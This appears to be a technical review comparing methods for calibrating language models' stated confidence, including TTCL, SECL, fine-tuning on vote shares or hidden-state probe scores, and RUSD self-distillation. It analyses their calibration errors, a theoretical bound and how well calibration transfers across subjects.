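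This set-up is realistic if someone has a fixed batch of questions to answer. But TTCL computes the untrained model's vote shares on those questions before training starts, and one could report those shares as confidence. The comparison with other label-free methods omits this baseline, so it can't show how much the training improves calibration.

On other subjects, they measured only accuracy, which mostly held steady. All eight adapted versions of Qwen3-4B scored lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 2.7 points on average, and higher on a test of following instructions, by 2.2 points. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the loss could be noise, although it is a little worrying that all eight versions dropped.

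### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far TTCL's confidence objective can be from the ideal one. For a question $x$ and a response $y$, let $s$ be the vote share of the answer and $p^{*}$ the probability that the response is correct. If $\epsilon$ is the average distance between them, then for any stated confidence $c$,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[(c-s)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(c-p^{*})^2\big]\Big|\le 2\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\mathbb E\,|s-p^{*}|.$$

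The proof is to factor the difference between the two squares as $(p^{*}-s)(2c-s-p^{*})$. The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value because $c$, $s$ and $p^{*}$ all lie between 0 and 1.

The bound is correct, but its proof doesn't address the hard problem of connecting how often the model gives an answer to whether that answer is correct. More rollouts only improve the estimate of that frequency. If all 32 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, $s$ is 1 and $p^{*}$ is 0, so TTCL trains the model to claim certainty. The bound is then 2, which restricts nothing, because the two averages can't differ by more than 1.

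A large $\epsilon$ doesn't prove that the targets are bad, either. Each answer to a question is either right or wrong, so $p^{*}$ is 1 or 0. In the 60/40 example, the vote shares are perfectly calibrated, yet $\epsilon$ is 0.48 and the bound is 0.96, which would allow almost any result.

Zhang and colleagues' factual tests suggest that the vote share was often too high. After TTCL, Qwen3-8B still stated 48% confidence on average on HotpotQA but was right 15% of the time. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident, stating 17% on average while answering half of the questions correctly. One possible reason is that different wordings of the same fact split the vote.

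Other evidence suggests that agreement is a weak sign of correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between agreement and correctness for GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA. The correlation for stated confidence was 0.21, but with 50 questions the difference is weak evidence that agreement is the better signal. On AIME problems, every signal was weak.

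*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) isolates the harm from wrong majorities. Its method estimates confidence by looking up how the model did on similar past questions. When majority votes replaced the true outcomes in that record, confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.25 on questions where the consensus was wrong. Labels from a weak but independent judge did work, which suggests that independent labels can help even if they aren't very accurate. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that calibration, unlike other kinds of self-consistency, requires some outside source of truth.

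### Asking the model whether it is right

Hedna and colleagues introduced SECL (self-calibrating language models) in April 2026. SECL prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and measures the probability it assigns to the word "True". This uses the fact that a model may be able to detect a wrong answer even when it can't produce the right one.

Models tend to agree with whatever answer they see, so SECL compares the answer with alternatives. On multiple-choice questions these are the other options, and on open questions the model writes four of its own. If $P(a)$ is the probability of "True" for answer $a$, the appendix defines the confidence target as

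$$t(a)=\frac{P(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}P(a')^{1/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers the answer and its alternatives and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose the model gives $108 a 90% probability of being true and gives four alternatives 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With $\tau=1$, the target is 0.90/2.10, or about 0.43. If the model gave all five answers 90%, the target would be only 0.20.

SECL caps the difference between the target and the stated confidence at 15 percentage points, then corrects by half of that capped difference. If the model states 95% and the target is 43%, one correction aims for 87.5%. SECL skips questions on which the two figures roughly agree. The judgements always come from the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its own targets. Training changes only a small set of added weights.

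To save computation, SECL measures the uncertainty of the model's token predictions as questions arrive and, when it rises enough to suggest a new kind of question, trains on the next 50. Depending on the model, it trained on only 6% to 26% of a stream of 2,000 questions. Most test questions therefore played no part in training, which makes the test stronger than TTCL's in that respect.

Hedna and colleagues report ECE over the whole stream, which has 500 questions from each of four test sets. Averaging the separate ECEs of the four sets gives a less flattering result:

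| Model | ECE, whole stream | ECE, average of four sets | AUROC | AUROC of the self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.198 → 0.079 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.225 → 0.106 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.273 → 0.191 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.252 → 0.174 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.675 |

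After SECL, expected calibration error (ECE) measured over the whole stream fell by 56% to 78%, but the average of the ECEs for the four sets fell by only 30% to 60%. Pooling the sets lets overconfidence on one subject cancel underconfidence on another. Gemma's final ECE was 0.056 over the whole stream but 0.356 on grade-school mathematics.

The models also learned the overall level of confidence much better than how to rank answers by confidence. In every model, the AUROC of stated confidence ended well below that of the self-judgement the model learned from. For Gemma and Phi, always stating the model's overall accuracy would have given a better Brier score than SECL did, although finding that accuracy takes labels.

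On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the self-judgement ranked answers well, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.82 for the three smaller models. After SECL, the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.34 and 0.45, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Comparing an answer with alternatives can apparently expose some misconceptions, but these models didn't learn to reflect that in their stated confidence.

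SECL trains without labels, but its settings may depend on them. For each model, Hedna and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE in their results, and these temperatures ranged from 0.7 to 3.0. For Llama 3.2-3B, using 1.5 instead of 0.7 would have raised the ECE of the self-judgement from 0.065 to 0.169, about the same as the ECE of the model's original stated confidence. With Qwen 2.5-3B, no temperature made the self-judgement better calibrated than the stated confidence, so there was nothing useful to learn. Reversing the order of subjects also reduced the improvement in ECE to between 16% and 60%.

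### Are vote shares a bad target after all?

Hedna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2-3B on vote shares, using ten rollouts per question and keeping the rest of SECL the same. ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. They conclude that the model learned to reproduce the overconfidence in its votes, which would be a problem for TTCL.

That explanation doesn't fit the reported numbers. The vote share itself had an ECE of 0.093, better than the untrained model's stated confidence, so training can't simply have passed on the calibration of its target. SECL's confidence scale also stops at 0.95, so with 56.4% accuracy, overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.386. A more likely cause is that SECL used the winning answer's vote share for every question, even when the model's own answer was different, whereas TTCL gives each answer its own share.

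Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, where they tested vote-share targets on new questions. They sampled 20 answers per question for a set of TriviaQA training questions, replaced the confidence in each answer with its vote share, and fine-tuned a model on 10,000 of the results. For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.063 on unseen TriviaQA questions, and from an average of 0.542 to 0.236 on three other sets of factual questions. Training on vote shares can therefore improve a model's calibration on questions it has never seen.

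The choice of training examples can ruin the method. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt with Gemma 3 4B, using ten answers to each of 2,000 questions. A filter kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was correct. Nearly all of these had a confidence target of 95%, and none had a target of 5%. The model's best strategy was therefore to write 95% every time. As with the filters for majority votes, removing wrong answers also removed the examples that would have taught the model to express low confidence.

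*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates vote shares without 32 rollouts per question, by checking whether one further answer agrees with the first. A single yes or no is a poor estimate of one question's vote share, but it is right on average, so a predictor of the vote share can be trained on many of them. According to the paper, this share isn't a probability of being correct.

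### Reading confidence from the hidden state

The main method that Xi and colleagues propose needs labels. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers. The probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right from the hidden state just before that answer, where the hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. They used the probe's scores, instead of vote shares, as the confidence figures in the fine-tuning texts. After fine-tuning, the model states its confidence in ordinary text and no longer needs the probe.

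These are ECEs for Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral:

| Confidence target | Labels needed | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, other sets | Ministral, TriviaQA | Ministral, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Vote share | No | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
| True accuracy on the question | Yes | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.251 |
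| Probe score | Yes | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| Probe score, averaged over the question | Yes | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

Surprisingly, true accuracy was a worse target than the probe's scores, and it beat the vote share in only one of the four columns. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's scores because they come from information in its own hidden state. True accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't contain, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question. This explanation fits their finding that models matched the probe's ranking more closely during training.

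The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. It separates right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only about 0.65, and choosing the answer it scores highest works about as well as a majority vote.

Xi and colleagues looked for stable misconceptions by shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions. When the model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, every measure of confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe's confidence was 0.67, so training it with labels on other questions didn't prevent high confidence in consistent wrong answers.

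### Judging attempts without calibrating them

A model's judgement of its own answers can also determine how much it learns from each one. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with reliability–uncertainty self-distillation (RUSD). The model writes one attempt at a question, and the teacher copy has the whole attempt as input while predicting its tokens. A frozen copy of the original model rates the attempt from 1 to 5. Neither step uses the correct answer.

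RUSD weights each attempt by the average of its reliability and uncertainty. Reliability is the judge's rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, times the judge's confidence, which is how sharply it favours that rating. Uncertainty is the average entropy of the student's token predictions, also scaled from 0 to 1. An attempt with a rating of 4, a judge confidence of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.26 gets a weight of 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.26, or about 0.36.

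Average accuracy over eleven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 70.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 74.6% to 76.7% for Qwen3-8B. Pan and colleagues didn't measure ECE, and their judge's confidence is a training weight, not a probability of being right. The judge also rated leniently, giving a 4 or 5 to at least 99% of completed attempts in the three summaries they report.

Between training steps 50 and 300, the smaller model's average uncertainty on highly rated attempts fell from 0.265 to 0.069. Among attempts rated 5, the share on which the judge was highly confident rose from 49% to 69%. Accuracy peaked at step 150 and then fell. The judge was the original version of the model and never changed, so the model was learning to write answers that the judge rated highly with more confidence, even after the answers had stopped improving.

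### Does learned calibration carry over to other subjects?

Calibration training on one subject usually improves calibration on another, but the remaining calibration error can be large. Zhang and colleagues used RLCR with true labels to calibrate Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on Natural Questions. ECE was 0.873 before any training and 0.730 after the mathematics training. Running TTCL on the unlabelled factual questions then reduced ECE to 0.290.

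This shows that TTCL can adapt a model to a new subject, but the mathematics training wasn't a useful first step. TTCL reached an ECE of 0.190 on the same questions when applied directly to the original model. Over four factual test sets and two model sizes, ECE after TTCL averaged 0.245 when starting from the original models and 0.296 when starting from those calibrated on mathematics.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from factual questions to mathematics, was much better than the paper suggests. Qwen3-4B had an average ECE of 0.579 on five sets of mathematics problems. RLCR training on factual questions lowered this to 0.232, and RLCR training on mathematics lowered it to 0.248. Perhaps a model that often fails on factual questions learns to state lower confidence in general, which also suits hard mathematics.

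Two other methods that use true labels had encouraging results when models trained on mathematics were tested on facts. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became better calibrated on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, although it could answer few of them. In *CALIBER* (2026), mathematics training improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, but some error remained. The fall from 0.873 to 0.730 was also an improvement, so these results are compatible with it and differ mainly in how much error was left.

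*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to rate their confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Skill at one task didn't reliably carry over to the other. Training on both tasks lowered ECE on three unfamiliar datasets by 0.04 compared with training on one task.

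Hidden states don't seem to contain a universal confidence signal either. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from training on hidden states from one domain and testing on another. Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA probe still ranked answers usefully on mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated there.

For repeated training, it also matters whether a calibrator still works after the model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested a separate calibrator on earlier and later versions of the same model. The calibrator's ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119, and its AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. It was less reliable on late checkpoints from RLCR, probably because their internal representations had changed too much.

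### The methods side by side

| Method | Signal | Labels | Cost | Reading of confidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTCL | Vote share of each answer | None in training | 32 rollouts per question in each of 10 to 40 passes | Stated | The model repeats a wrong answer |
| SECL | The model's judgement of its answer against alternatives | None in training, but the chosen temperatures match the best labelled results | About 2 to 5 forward passes per question | Stated | The self-judgement is no better than the stated confidence |
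| Fine-tuning on vote shares | Vote share of each answer | None for the targets | 20 rollouts per training question, then one fine-tuning run | Stated | Correct answers split the vote |
| Fine-tuning on probe scores | Hidden state before the answer | Known answers for 10,000 questions | The same, plus the probe | Stated | The model holds a stable misconception |
| RUSD | The model's rating and token uncertainty | None in training | One rollout, one teacher pass and one judge pass per attempt | Not measured | Certainty rises after accuracy has peaked |

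We can't rank these methods by their ECEs, because they were tested with different models and questions. Zhang and colleagues, however, tested votes and self-judgement on the same mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B, average ECE was 0.112 with TTCL and 0.248 with the plain probability of "True". But TTCL had trained on those problems, and the self-judgement didn't include the comparison with alternatives that made it work much better in SECL.
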